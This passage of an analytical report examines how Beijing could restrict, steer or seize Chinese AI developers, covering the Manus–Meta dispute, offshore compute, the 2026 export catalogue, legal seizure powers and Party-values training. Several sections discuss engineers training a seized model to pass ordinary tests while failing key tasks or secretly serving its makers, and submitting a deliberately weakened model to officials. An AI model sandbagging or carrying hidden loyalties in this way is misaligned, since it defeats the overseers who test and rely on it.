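Damien Ma, director of the research centre Carnegie China, thinks "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent (Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*). Lin Junyang's choice fits this view, since several investors and large companies approached him when he left Alibaba and he found generous backing in Shanghai. But restrictions could also explain his choice, since he had been one of Alibaba's most senior researchers and set up Pragmatik after officials had begun to restrict such people. If he was on the list, he may have had no realistic chance of starting a company in California.

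### Preventing departure and compelling effort

A state may be able to stop researchers from leaving without being able to make them do good work. The inequality used earlier, p × s × L > G, shows why. Suppose an engineer would lose 100 if punished, and the state is 90% likely to punish any defiance it notices. If it notices 95% of attempts to leave the country, the expected loss from trying is about 86. If it notices only 10% of cases in which an engineer keeps a good idea private or stops checking for subtle errors, the expected loss from doing so is 9. An engineer who would gain 20 from either leaving or holding back will therefore stay in China and hold back.

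The numbers are invented, but the gap between them is realistic. A border officer can see whether a researcher has boarded a plane, but no official can see that a researcher thought of an experiment and didn't propose it. Even colleagues would find this hard to detect, because most research ideas fail and a month without good results is normal.

Forced work has nevertheless produced good technology. Under Stalin, the Soviet secret police ran design bureaus staffed by prisoners. The aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev, arrested in 1937, led the design of the Tu-2 bomber in one of them, and Sergei Korolev, who later ran the Soviet space programme, worked under him. The prisoners had unusually strong reasons to succeed, because success could lead to release and the alternative was a labour camp, which Korolev had already experienced. Their managers could also judge the work easily by testing whether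 a bomber reached its specified speed and range.

An AI developer's work is partly like this. Officials could set engineers a target, such as a score on a hacking test, and reward or punish them by the result. But a target is useful only if whoever sets it knows what is achievable. A team that could build a model twice as good as its rivals' could deliver one 10% better and still collect the reward. Officials would be least able to notice this when the firm was furthest ahead, which is when it would concern them most.

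In October 1946 Soviet authorities moved more than 2,000 German specialists and many of their relatives to the Soviet Union, most of them in a single night. They housed a group of rocket engineers on an island in a lake. These engineers helped Soviet engineers reproduce the V-2 missile and produced their own designs, but the Soviets did not trust them with the most secret work. The Germans became less useful because they were cut off from current developments, and nearly all had gone home within about a decade. A Chinese ministry that took over a developer's staff might make the same mistake if its security rules cut researchers off from the colleagues and competitors' papers that keep them current.

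Most researchers under travel controls will probably keep working hard. They have salaries, often shares, and an interest in the problem, and many presumably want China to catch up with the United States. Their managers can also judge their work much better than an official could. But all of this depends on the firm's leaders being willing to cooperate. If the state had arrested the founder and the managers shared the engineers' resentment, nobody with the skill to detect half-hearted work would have a reason to report it.

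For this reason, taking over a team may be more promising than punishing it. One contributor to ChinaTalk's essay imagines the authorities absorbing part of an existing laboratory instead of building a secret one, because there are so few star researchers to recruit. Keeping a team together, with the same pay and most of the same managers, would preserve much of its tacit knowledge. The contributor adds that Beijing would probably be wary of bringing researchers with long overseas experience into secret work, but might have no alternative.

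## Can a Chinese AI firm move its staff, compute or incorporation out of reach?

A developer whose researchers need permission to travel could still try to move staff or computers abroad, or register its parent company there. Staff who live abroad are safe from arrest, computers abroad are safe from a raid or a power cut, and a foreign parent company makes it harder for officials to decide who owns the firm. But a firm that makes only one of these moves is still exposed through the other two, as the founders of the start-up Manus learned in 2026.

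### Manus leaves and comes back

Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks, such as booking travel, with little supervision. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, launched the Manus agent from Beijing in March 2025, and Chinese state media hailed it as the next DeepSeek. Manus had no model of its own and used Western ones. In May 2025 the American investment firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round. Two months later, according to a Reuters report in Hong Kong's The Standard, Manus closed its Chinese offices, laid off dozens of employees and moved to Singapore without asking Chinese regulators. *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026) suggests that Manus moved partly because of American rules, which largely bar investment in Chinese AI and keep Nvidia's best chips out of China.

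Meta bought Manus in December 2025 for about $2 billion. China's commerce ministry opened an investigation in January 2026, days after the sale closed. In March the NDRC, the state planning agency, summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing from Singapore, where both lived. Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) reports that officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China.

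On 27 April the NDRC prohibited foreign investment in Manus and told the parties to withdraw from the deal. By then the earlier investors had been paid, and Manus's staff had moved into Meta's Singapore offices, where work continued without the two founders. Gordon thought it unclear how Meta could unwind the purchase. But Meta cut ties in June, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026), and in August Manus announced it was independent again.

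Manus has done well since its split from Meta. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars, reports that the company raised more than US$500 million in October. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and Tencent took part. Manus had reportedly sought a valuation of $4 billion, twice what Meta agreed to pay. It is also moving part of its business back to China, fifteen months after leaving. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that Manus is reopening its Beijing office and hiring heavily.

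Beijing did not get everything it wanted, because Manus's engineers had already worked inside Meta for months and no order could undo what their colleagues there had learned from them.

### What gave Beijing its hold

Beijing could detain the founders because they came when it summoned them. They may have hoped to settle the matter in person, or worried about relatives in China. But the exit bans alone did not undo the sale, because Meta owned the company by April and had to be the one to give it up.

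Meta had its own reasons to comply. It had paid for a team whose two leaders could no longer come to work, and it sells billions of dollars of advertising to Chinese exporters every year. The investors who had sold their shares also had to cooperate to unwind the deal. One of them was Tencent, which has a lot to lose from a quarrel with the Chinese government.

If Manus had left no people or assets in China, and its founders had stayed in Singapore, it might well have escaped. The NDRC could have issued the same order, but Singapore's police would not have enforced it. Beijing would have had to apply pressure through Tencent and Meta's Chinese advertisers, and Meta might have decided the team was worth the trouble. To be fairly safe, a firm needs its founders, their close relatives, its main investors and any buyer to be out of Beijing's reach.

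The Manus case is an imperfect guide to what would happen to a firm with decisive AI capability. Gordon doubts that the company was especially strategic, and thinks Beijing may have acted because the move to Singapore was so obviously an attempt to shed its Chinese identity. Neither Meta nor the American government had much reason to fight for an agent built on Western models. China and the United States would both fight harder over a model that could break into the other's networks.

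Beijing was also slow. Manus moved in July 2025, and the first public sign of an investigation came about six months later, after the sale. That would have been enough time for a firm that needed only a few months abroad to become indispensable to another government. The authorities have since tried to close this gap with new State Council rules on outbound investment, in force since 1 July 2026. 荣 (2026) explains in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* that these rules govern where a Chinese AI company's people and shares go, while a revised export catalogue would define which technologies the state wants to keep. Gordon also cites a Bloomberg report that Beijing was considering requiring AI companies to get approval before raising American money, and had already warned Moonshot and ByteDance.

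### A parent company in the Cayman Islands

Many Chinese technology companies already have a parent company incorporated abroad. Chinese law limits foreign ownership of some internet businesses, so founders set up a parent in the Cayman Islands and sell its shares to foreign investors. The parent usually owns a Hong Kong company, which owns a subsidiary on the mainland. That subsidiary signs contracts with a separate operating company, which holds the licences and whose legal owners are the founders or trusted employees. The contracts give the parent the profits and control of the business. Weibo, for example, has such contracts with the four employees who own 99% of its operating company, Weimeng.

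This arrangement lets investors trade shares in the parent under Cayman law and makes it easier for a founder to raise dollars. It does little to protect the firm from the Chinese state, because officials can ignore the Cayman parent and deal with the operating company, which has the licences and the staff. The structure also gives Beijing a way to hurt foreign investors, because the contracts that connect the two companies depend on Chinese courts. If a court declared the contracts void, the foreign shareholders would own a company with no business.

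StepFun, a Shanghai start-up, dismantled its offshore structure in April 2026, probably for practical reasons. Shanghai state investors had joined in January, and state funds can hold shares in a mainland company more simply than in a Cayman one. Having a Cayman parent also no longer exempts a company from needing clearance from China's securities regulator to list in Hong Kong. The Manus investigation, by then in its fourth month, had made a foreign parent look suspicious. StepFun gave up some access to dollar investors but very little protection from the Chinese state.

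A real move is much more demanding. Ben Chester Cheong, a law lecturer in Singapore, told Reuters that companies may have to show where their managers sit, who owns their intellectual property, and where they do research and store data. A frontier developer that could show all this would already have moved most of its business.

### Computers abroad

American export controls keep the best Nvidia chips out of China, so Chinese developers rent them in data centres in other countries. An engineer in Hangzhou can train a model remotely on machines in Malaysia, where Chinese police cannot enter the data centre or cut off its electricity.

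Moving its computers abroad protects the firm only if some of its staff move too, because Chinese police can still enter its office in Hangzhou. An engineer there who holds the passwords could copy the weights back to China, stop a training run or delete the model, and would probably do so if a police officer were in the room. To remove this danger, the firm would have to give control of the machines to people who live abroad and whose families also live abroad.

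The United States has made it harder for Chinese firms to move their computing abroad. Since 19 November 2026 it has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times, Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to this computing power entirely. A firm that moved its computing abroad to get away from Beijing would therefore depend on permission from Washington. It might escape the rule by ceasing to be a Chinese company, but changing its registered address is unlikely to be enough.

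Beijing, in contrast, has so far made overseas computing fairly easy because it needs the capacity. Xinhua reports that under the draft export rules, a Chinese company that builds and runs its own data centre abroad would get a licence almost automatically. Officials seem to worry more about the data sent abroad. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* cites a July Financial Times report that the commerce ministry had asked developers about limiting the transfer of key training data abroad.

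The American rule may even strengthen Beijing's leverage, because a laboratory that loses its foreign chips has to train on domestic ones, in buildings Chinese officials can enter and on electricity they can cut off.

### From the July talks to the October catalogue

Model weights are the easiest part of a developer to move, and Beijing spent much of 2026 deciding how to control them. The talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access, reportedly led by the commerce ministry, also covered unreleased models, Reuters reported on 7 July. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) offers a convincing explanation for the talks. Washington was working with American developers to decide who could use tools like Mythos, while Beijing had no standard procedure for blocking a model before release or choosing who would get it. If a Chinese firm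 published the weights of a Mythos-level model, foreigners without access to Mythos could use them to attack China.

Ten days after the Reuters report, Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source, but he also called for security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two. On 27 July Moonshot published the full Kimi K3 system. One reason officials might tolerate such releases is that Chinese models had accounted for 41% of downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face over the past year, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

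On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. Exporters could not sell prohibited technologies abroad and would need a licence for restricted ones. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, published by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to the state broadcaster, traces the draft to the first half of 2026 and describes how officials consulted leading firms and revised the AI entries as the technology advanced. So the July talks were probably part of this process.

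The table lists the main tests for models and agents, mostly as 荣 reports them. "Core" and "important" data are categories in Chinese law for information that bears on national security, and core data is the more sensitive of the two.

| Technology | Test | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Trained on China's core data | Prohibited |
| Large models | Trained on China's important data | Restricted |
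| Core technology of large models | Any one of: at least 10²⁶ operations of computing; at least 2 trillion parameters (weights); capability in the world's top ten | Restricted |
| Agents that plan for themselves | Break a job into 20 or more steps with 80% accuracy, and complete 90% of the steps | Restricted |
| High-performance agents | Mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited |
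| AI that writes and mutates malicious code | None reported | Prohibited |
| AI that helps find software flaws | None reported | Restricted |

An official can apply the size test without knowing much about AI. MiniMax's M4, with 2.74 trillion parameters, exceeds the threshold, as do Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek V4 Pro falls below it with 1.6 trillion, but 荣 counted it among the world's ten best models in October, which would also qualify it. The ranking test is less stable because, like DeepSeek's tiers, it depends on how good rival models are. Every Chinese model had dropped out of the top ten on Artificial Analysis's index by 8 December, according to Huxiu.

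The computing threshold is high. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed to train a model as

6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. Most large Chinese models use only a small part of their parameters at a time. If N is 100 billion, a developer would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶. Reinforcement learning adds to the total, but a very good model could still stay below the line. A firm could also stop at 1.9 trillion parameters. The ranking test is then the only one of the three left to catch the model, and a secret model has no ranking.

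### What firms must already do

Part of the system is already in force. The official announcement by 商务部 (2026), the commerce ministry, requires exporters to register any transfer of a listed technology before it happens, from 16 October until the final catalogue takes effect. The requirement includes transfers that had begun but not finished. A firm has to register if it

- transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent;
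- licenses someone abroad to use it;
- comes under a foreign owner or controller, if it holds the technology in China; or
- does anything else for which the ministry demands registration.

The form covers who is sending and receiving the technology, the destination country, the technology's purpose and the deal's value. The ministry would now probably learn of a sale like Meta's purchase of Manus before it closed, provided the agent met one of the tests.

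Registration gives officials information but does not require their approval. According to the account 玉渊谭天, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October and then completed an open-source release and overseas licensing. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) also cites the account's assurance that AI companies could continue business as usual.

The final rules would also let most foreign business continue. Foreigners could still use restricted models through apps, websites and APIs (connections that let other software send requests to a model), because the model stays on the developer's servers. Installing a restricted model on a customer's machines abroad would generally require a licence, although small versions that run on a user's own device would not. The rules would not cover models that are already open, and new open releases would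 get automatic licences, as 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) explains.

This treatment of open models is much milder than the restrictions officials discussed in July, when they reportedly considered stopping foreigners from downloading weights. Developers may have persuaded them to soften the rules. But open models still need a licence, even if it is granted automatically, and officials could later start refusing some applications without writing a new law. A firm planning to defy the state could not count on the exemption lasting.

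### Publishing the weights

Publishing its weights is the only way a firm can put something permanently out of the state's reach without moving anyone. A founder who later escaped could use the same model in London or Abu Dhabi, and foreign customers could keep using it even if the police had closed the firm.

The firm would lose its advantage, because the security services and every rival developer could download the file too. It would keep only its ability to build the next model, and its people and most of its computers would still be in China.

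A founder might gain more by threatening to publish a model than by publishing it. Suppose a trusted colleague in Singapore held a copy of a model that could break into government networks, and would release it if the police arrested the founder. Officials would have to weigh the arrest against losing a secret weapon and risking attacks on China's own systems. In the earlier inequality, p × s × L > G, the threat lowers s, the chance of punishment.

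The threat has serious weaknesses, though. The founder can carry it out only once, and the police could respond by arresting everyone else who helped. It also becomes less effective as other developers catch up, which took only a few months in late 2026. Officials who took the threat seriously would also have a strong reason to find the colleague's relatives.

A firm could instead send the weights secretly to one ally, which would keep the model away from rivals. M4's 2.7 terabytes would take about six hours to transfer over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and officials might learn of it only afterwards, if at all. The ally would still need enough chips to run the model, and probably a government willing to protect the ally from Beijing.

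### Would a foreign government take the firm in?

Other governments would want a firm with decisive AI capability much more than they wanted Manus, and some government would probably offer it visas, chips and protection. But few could give it all three. Singapore has close trade ties with China, and Manus's headquarters there did not save its sale to Meta. A Gulf state has money and cheap energy, but its best AI chips come from American companies, on conditions that the US government sets.

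The United States is the strongest candidate to host the firm because it has the chips and can withstand Chinese retaliation. But American officials would have good reason to be suspicious. They would want to examine the model for secret loyalties and question the staff about links to Chinese intelligence, and would probably insist on a say in who could use the system. After leaving China to escape an order to hand over the best model, the founder would receive a similar order from Washington.

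Getting out of China would be harder than finding a host. To use invented numbers, suppose a firm needs 30 engineers to keep developing its model, and each has a 90% chance of leaving without alerting the authorities. If these chances are independent, the chance that all 30 get out is only 4%. If AI systems do most of the research and the firm needs just three people, the chance is 73%. Automated research would therefore make this exit much more realistic. The firm could leave its offices and most of its staff behind and start again with a few founders, a copy of the weights and someone else's data centre.

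Even if the founders got the model out of China, the firm might not keep its lead. Unless they destroyed every copy in China before leaving, the state could take one, and it and the host country would have the same model. Once the host had the weights, it would need the founders less. Their value to it would then depend on whether they could build a better model with a small team in a country where they had few friends.

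Gordon suggests that founders who expect these obstacles may set up abroad from the start, in Singapore or the United States, before they have anything that Beijing wants to keep. Most of them would not yet be on the travel-control list.

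## Could the state seize the data centres and the model weights?

The police can take any machines a developer keeps in China, along with the files on them. Officials might order a seizure to stop the firm, copy its model, or carry on its research. The police could stop the firm in minutes and copy the model in an afternoon. Carrying on the research would be much harder, because it needs people as well as machines.

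### The legal powers

The broadest power to take private property comes from the National Defence Mobilisation Law, which China's legislature revised in August 2026. People's Daily's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026) gives the new text. Under Article 13, the legislature's Standing Committee can order a national or partial mobilisation when China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or "development interests" are under threat. If the threat is direct and urgent, Article 14 lets the State Council and the Central Military Commission act at once and report to the committee at the same time. The reference to development interests is new, and 愛傳媒's *大陸國防動員法16年來首次大修 增加以黨領軍、習近平強軍思想、平戰轉換條文* (2026) interprets it as extending mobilisation to matters such as technology supply chain security.

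After a mobilisation order, local governments can take civilian resources if state reserves cannot meet the need in time. The April 2026 draft of the law defined these resources as facilities, equipment, premises and other goods that organisations or individuals own or use. A data centre qualifies, even if the developer only rents it. The draft covered only requisition, in which the state borrows property, returns it after use and pays for any loss. CPPR's *China National Defense Mobilization law* confirms that the final law also allows expropriation, in which the state takes ownership.

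By 2020, Article 51 of the National Defence Law, which China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020) carries in English, let the state "expropriate or requisition" equipment and premises for mobilisation. Thorne (2024), in *China's National Defense Mobilization System*, described a system that already covered emergencies other than war. The Institute for the Study of War's *China Taiwan Update September 4 2026* (2026) treats expropriation as a new power and suggests that Beijing could now use mobilisation law short of war, but given these earlier powers, both changes are smaller than they sound.

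The law fits model weights less well than buildings, because the draft's definition lists physical things and officials cannot meaningfully return a file they have copied. Data and software appear in other articles. Article 47 requires organisations with military research or production tasks to stockpile them, and under Article 49 the suppliers of such organisations "must give priority" to military needs. Hoffman, in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, concludes that the law treats a model like Kimi K3 as an asset the state can mobilise. But these two articles apply only to firms that have a military task or supply a firm that does. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in June 2026, found no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories were deeply involved in military work. The army would have to bring the developer into a military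 project before it could use either article.

Officials who wanted only the weights could use the Data Security Law of 2021, which needs no mobilisation order. It defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form, which would include weights. Article 35 lets police and state security officers obtain data to protect national security or investigate a crime, once they have official approval, and requires the organisations and people concerned to cooperate. A company that refuses faces a fine of at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). That is trivial compared with the value of a frontier model, so the officers' power to take the disks and arrest the managers matters far more.

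Two other laws would help the state. Article 77 of the National Security Law of 2015 obliges companies and citizens to give the security agencies and the military "necessary support and assistance". Under the state secrets law, officials can classify scientific and technical matters. If they classified a model, an employee who sent a copy abroad could go to prison.

The mobilisation law could also help officials before any dispute. Article 26 requires organisations to supply truthful, complete and timely information for peacetime surveys of what the country could mobilise. Officials could use these surveys to ask each developer how many chips it has and where they are. But a firm could answer honestly about its chips and still hide what it was running on them.

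Gaps in these laws would probably not delay a determined leadership for long. Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* notes that Beijing often uses legislation to formalise what officials already do.

### Who owns and runs the data centres

China's large platforms own much of their computing capacity and rent more space from specialist operators such as GDS and Chindata. DeepSeek started with a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia chips that High-Flyer, Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, had already built. Other start-ups rely more on rented machines. Alibaba reportedly paid for part of its 2024 stake in Moonshot with credits for its cloud service.

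The state owns much of the rest. The state-owned companies China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom run many large data centres and most of the cables connecting them. The Cairo Review reports that the agency supervising the largest state-owned companies is pushing them to invest more in compute. Two other state companies, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, deliver most of the country's electricity.

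Officials may therefore be able to stop a developer that rents its machines just by calling the company that owns them. Alibaba, for example, could disconnect a start-up's machines without affecting its other customers, and it has much more to lose from a quarrel with Beijing than from losing a customer. A developer with its own building could run a little longer on emergency generators if officials cut its power, but these usually have fuel for only a day or two, and the police could arrive well before it ran out.

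### Stopping, copying and carrying on

Consider a model with 3 trillion parameters, slightly larger than MiniMax's M4. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 3 terabytes, or 24 trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 gigabits, or 10 billion bits, a second would copy them in

24,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 2,400 seconds,

which is 40 minutes.

To run the model, the state would have to load all of it into the memory of AI chips. A common type of chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the model's 3,000 gigabytes of weights would need 38 chips. These chips usually come in machines of eight, and five machines would hold the weights with 200 gigabytes left for the data the model produces as it runs. The state could not save memory by loading only part of the model. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token (Grogan, 2026, *The End of the Foundation Model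 Era*), but the next token may need different ones.

A ministry could easily find five machines, but it would need more to run many copies at once, for example to search thousands of programs for flaws. With 10,000 chips, it could run 250 copies.

Grogan argues that a government with the weights can use a model without depending on the company that made it. This is largely true of the model as it was when seized. But Grogan also argues that capability increasingly comes from a whole system, in which the model works with search tools, other programs and software that coordinates several steps. If a ministry took only the weights, the model might perform worse than it had inside the firm. The ministry would also need to take the surrounding software and someone who knew how to set it up.

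Building a successor takes far more compute. Suppose the next model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and trains on 40 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb 6 × N × D, training takes

6 × 100 billion × 40 trillion = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, 10,000 chips would finish the run in about 69 days. The 38 chips that could hold the old model would take about 50 years. These figures cover a single successful run, and developers also use a lot of compute on experiments and failures.

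| Aim | What the state needs | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the firm | Control of its power or network | Minutes |
| Copy the model | The right file, any keys to it, and 3 terabytes of storage | 40 minutes |
| Run the copy | At least 38 chips and the surrounding software | Hours to days |
| Build a successor | Thousands of chips, training data and a skilled team | Months, or much longer without the original team |

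Seizing the firm's main data centre might give the state thousands of chips, but it would still need the engineers' tacit knowledge. The drone industry suggests how hard it can be for the state to turn civilian industry to its own purposes. China makes about 70% of the world's drones, but according to Domino Theory, researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology estimate that the industry could meet only 60% of the country's wartime needs, mainly because civilian firms are difficult to mobilise. An AI laboratory would probably be harder to mobilise than a drone factory, because its staff have to invent new designs rather than keep making an existing one.

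### Encryption, spare copies and sabotage

The firm can encrypt its weights so that a stolen disk is useless without the key. Its machines normally have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and a power cut would erase the decrypted copy from memory. Officials who wanted both to stop the firm and to copy its model would therefore have to secure the running machines or the keys before cutting the power.

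The firm could make this harder by dividing the key among several people, some of them abroad, so that no one in China could unlock the file alone. It could also use chips designed to keep the weights secret from whoever operates the machine. Neither method would protect much against officers who can force the staff to keep the model running, because they could use the model through its normal interface without obtaining the file.

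A developer with many users needs many full copies of its model, perhaps in several cities. Officials would have to disconnect all of them at once to stop the firm, but they could take the weights from any one. A secret model used only for research might exist in just two or three places, so the staff could delete every copy more quickly. A copy in another country would not stop Beijing from using one seized in China.

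Sabotage could do the most damage if officials did not notice it. If engineers deleted the weights, the loss would be obvious, and the state could look for backups or punish those responsible. But a sabotaged model might pass ordinary tests and fail at the tasks a ministry cared about most. Engineers might also have trained it to secretly serve the firm's leaders. Officials could ask a rival developer to compare the seized weights with the model that customers had been using, but they could not do this for a model the firm had never released.

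The threat of sabotage gives the firm some leverage before a raid, because officials who expect to get a damaged model have less reason to send the police. The threat does not help if officials only want to close the firm.

### Arm China and Nexperia

A dispute at Arm's joint venture in China shows that a company's legal owners can lack physical control of it. Arm, the British processor designer, owned 49% of the venture, and investors led by a Chinese fund owned the rest. In June 2020 the venture's board voted 7 to 1 to dismiss its chief executive, Allen Wu, over alleged conflicts of interest. Wu refused to go. He was still the company's registered legal representative and held its seal, the stamp that makes a Chinese company's documents binding. The shareholders could not remove him until April 2022, when the authorities in Shenzhen registered a new legal representative and the board's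 chosen managers took over.

Holding the seal let Wu resist the shareholders, but not the registration office. A Chinese founder in a dispute with the state would be in a weaker position than Wu, because the state runs that office and could replace the legal representative at any time. But the Arm case shows that officials can leave a dispute unresolved for a long time, even when they have the power to end it.

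Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government, fearing that Nexperia's technology and production would move to China, took the power to block the company's major decisions. A court in Amsterdam then suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and gave an independent trustee control of almost all the shares, so Wingtech lost control of the company under Dutch law.

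The plant in Dongguan, in southern China, packaged about 70% of Nexperia's chips and kept operating under local management. Beijing banned exports of the plant's products on 4 October, and the Chinese unit told staff they could ignore instructions from the Netherlands. Later that month the Dutch side stopped sending the plant the silicon wafers it made into finished chips. Carmakers in several countries ran short. The Dutch government suspended its order in November, after China had begun to allow some exports, but the court's suspension of Zhang stayed in force.

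The Dutch could dismiss the chief executive but could not run the plant in Dongguan. The local managers controlled the plant but needed wafers from Europe, so neither side's part of the business worked properly without the other's.

In 2023, Russia put the local businesses of Danone and Carlsberg under "temporary management". It could do this because their factories were in Russia, even though their headquarters were in Paris and Copenhagen. In *China’s New Mobilisation Law Learns From Russia*, Kwiatkowski uses the case as a warning to foreign companies in China.

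If Beijing seized a developer whose staff and machines were all in China, it would have both legal authority over the firm and possession of the machines. If the firm trained its models in Malaysia, Beijing, like the Dutch government, would have authority over the company but not possession of the data centre. It could reach the machines only through engineers in China who could log in remotely.

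### Steering before seizure

The Cairo Review argues that Beijing would try many other measures before it took over a laboratory. It already has licences, procurement, state-owned partners and control over the allocation of compute, so it can make a private company serve national goals without changing its owner. If officials wanted more control, they would probably start with tighter licensing, a stronger Party presence, guaranteed government access to models and direct instructions. Formal nationalisation would come only if these failed. The essay calls this approach steering and gives five conditions under which Beijing would consider harder measures:

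- A single developer or model becomes indispensable and resists the state's guidance, especially on military or security matters.
- A model causes a serious safety or political incident, such as a major cyberattack or widespread unrest.
- War or an acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to compute.
- The United States crosses a dangerous threshold in AI while China still depends on firms whose interests differ from the state's.
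- The state loses control over compute because developers rely on foreign data centres or foreign capital.

China already partly meets some of these conditions. Its developers rent machines abroad, and Mythos showed that American firms had reached a dangerous level of hacking capability. Beijing responded in October with a draft export catalogue and a registration system, which fits the essay's prediction that the state would steer developers before seizing them. There is no public record of the state seizing a frontier developer.

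The argument against seizure is that it could ruin what the state wanted. A nationalised laboratory might lose its best researchers and work more slowly, and its remaining staff might put pleasing their superiors ahead of research. According to the essay, it could then fall behind even with privileged access to state compute. This is a strong objection to a takeover meant to speed up research, but a much weaker one if officials only want a copy of the current model or think that a dangerous project has to stop.

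Steering also assumes that the firm responds to pressure. If a developer is indispensable and defiant, steering has failed and the first condition is met. Beijing would then be most tempted to seize the firm just when its researchers were hardest to replace.

### ChinaTalk's three scenarios

In July 2026, four ChinaTalk writers estimated how Beijing would treat the first Chinese Mythos-level model. They imagined that Z.ai had built it and named it GLM 6.

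In the open scenario, Z.ai publishes the weights as usual, and security experts discover within days what the model can do. Beijing cannot recall the model, so it accepts the risk and examines later models more closely before release.

The controlled scenario is a Chinese version of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited release of Mythos. Z.ai discovers the model's abilities in its own tests and proposes the arrangement to the CAC. Ministries and companies such as State Grid get access first and repair their systems, while the Ministry of State Security looks for flaws to use abroad. Officials then keep delaying a wider release because none of them wants to be blamed if something goes wrong. By the time most Chinese companies get access, other developers have built similar models.

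In the closed scenario, state testers recognise the model's value and the government keeps the full version for itself. Z.ai gets a lucrative contract and some of its rivals' compute, and releases a weakened version to the public. Researchers on government projects have to surrender their passports. Z.ai still looks like an ordinary company from the outside.

| Writer | Open release | Controlled release | Kept by the state |
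|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Average | 32.5% | 45% | 22.5% |

The average hides disagreement about how the Party treats strategic technology. Jordan thinks Xi Jinping learned from the crackdown on technology companies that he cannot rely on the state to produce the breakthroughs it needs. Lily doubts that officials would expect to improve on what private firms have already achieved. Irene gives more weight to China's secret nuclear, missile and satellite programmes, and argues that a model is easier to hide than a mine or a factory. Her argument is plausible, but her forecast is hard to check because a successful secret programme would leave little public evidence.

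The closest real case since then is MiniMax's partial release of M4, which seems to fall between the open and controlled scenarios. There is no sign that a ministry seized the model or decided what the company would release.

Even in the closed scenario, the state makes a deal with Z.ai instead of raiding it. A deal would keep the team together, so it would sustain the research better than any police action could. But it works because Z.ai's leaders remember how Beijing punished Ant Group and hand the model over for testing. A founder with decisive AI capability might be less afraid and submit a weaker model.

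## Would training models to uphold Party values stop a developer from defecting?

A founder who planned to submit a weaker model would need help to prepare the files and hide the better one. AI systems given this work might refuse or alert an official if they put the Party ahead of the founder. China already makes developers give their public chatbots some political training. More of this training might produce systems that put the Party first, but the present rules aim at something much easier.

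### What the rules require

The Interim Measures of 2023, the rules behind the CAC's filing process, require providers of public AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". The Party has promoted these twelve values since 2012, and they include prosperity, the rule of law, patriotism and integrity. The measures also forbid content that incites subversion, damages the national image or undermines national unity, as Wang (2026) explains in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*.

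A national standard that took effect in November 2025 turns these phrases into tests. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) lists 31 risks, eight of them under core socialist values and the rest under headings such as discrimination and privacy. The standard is formally only recommended, but it supports the filing process, so a developer can't easily ignore it.

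| What the developer checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Not fixed | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data after filtering | 4,000 items by hand, 10% of the total by software | 96% acceptable by hand, 98% by software |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
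| Questions it should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |

The developer also keeps a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and updates it weekly. The question banks need monthly updates. To pass, a chatbot has to give acceptable answers to questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so it can't refuse everything political.

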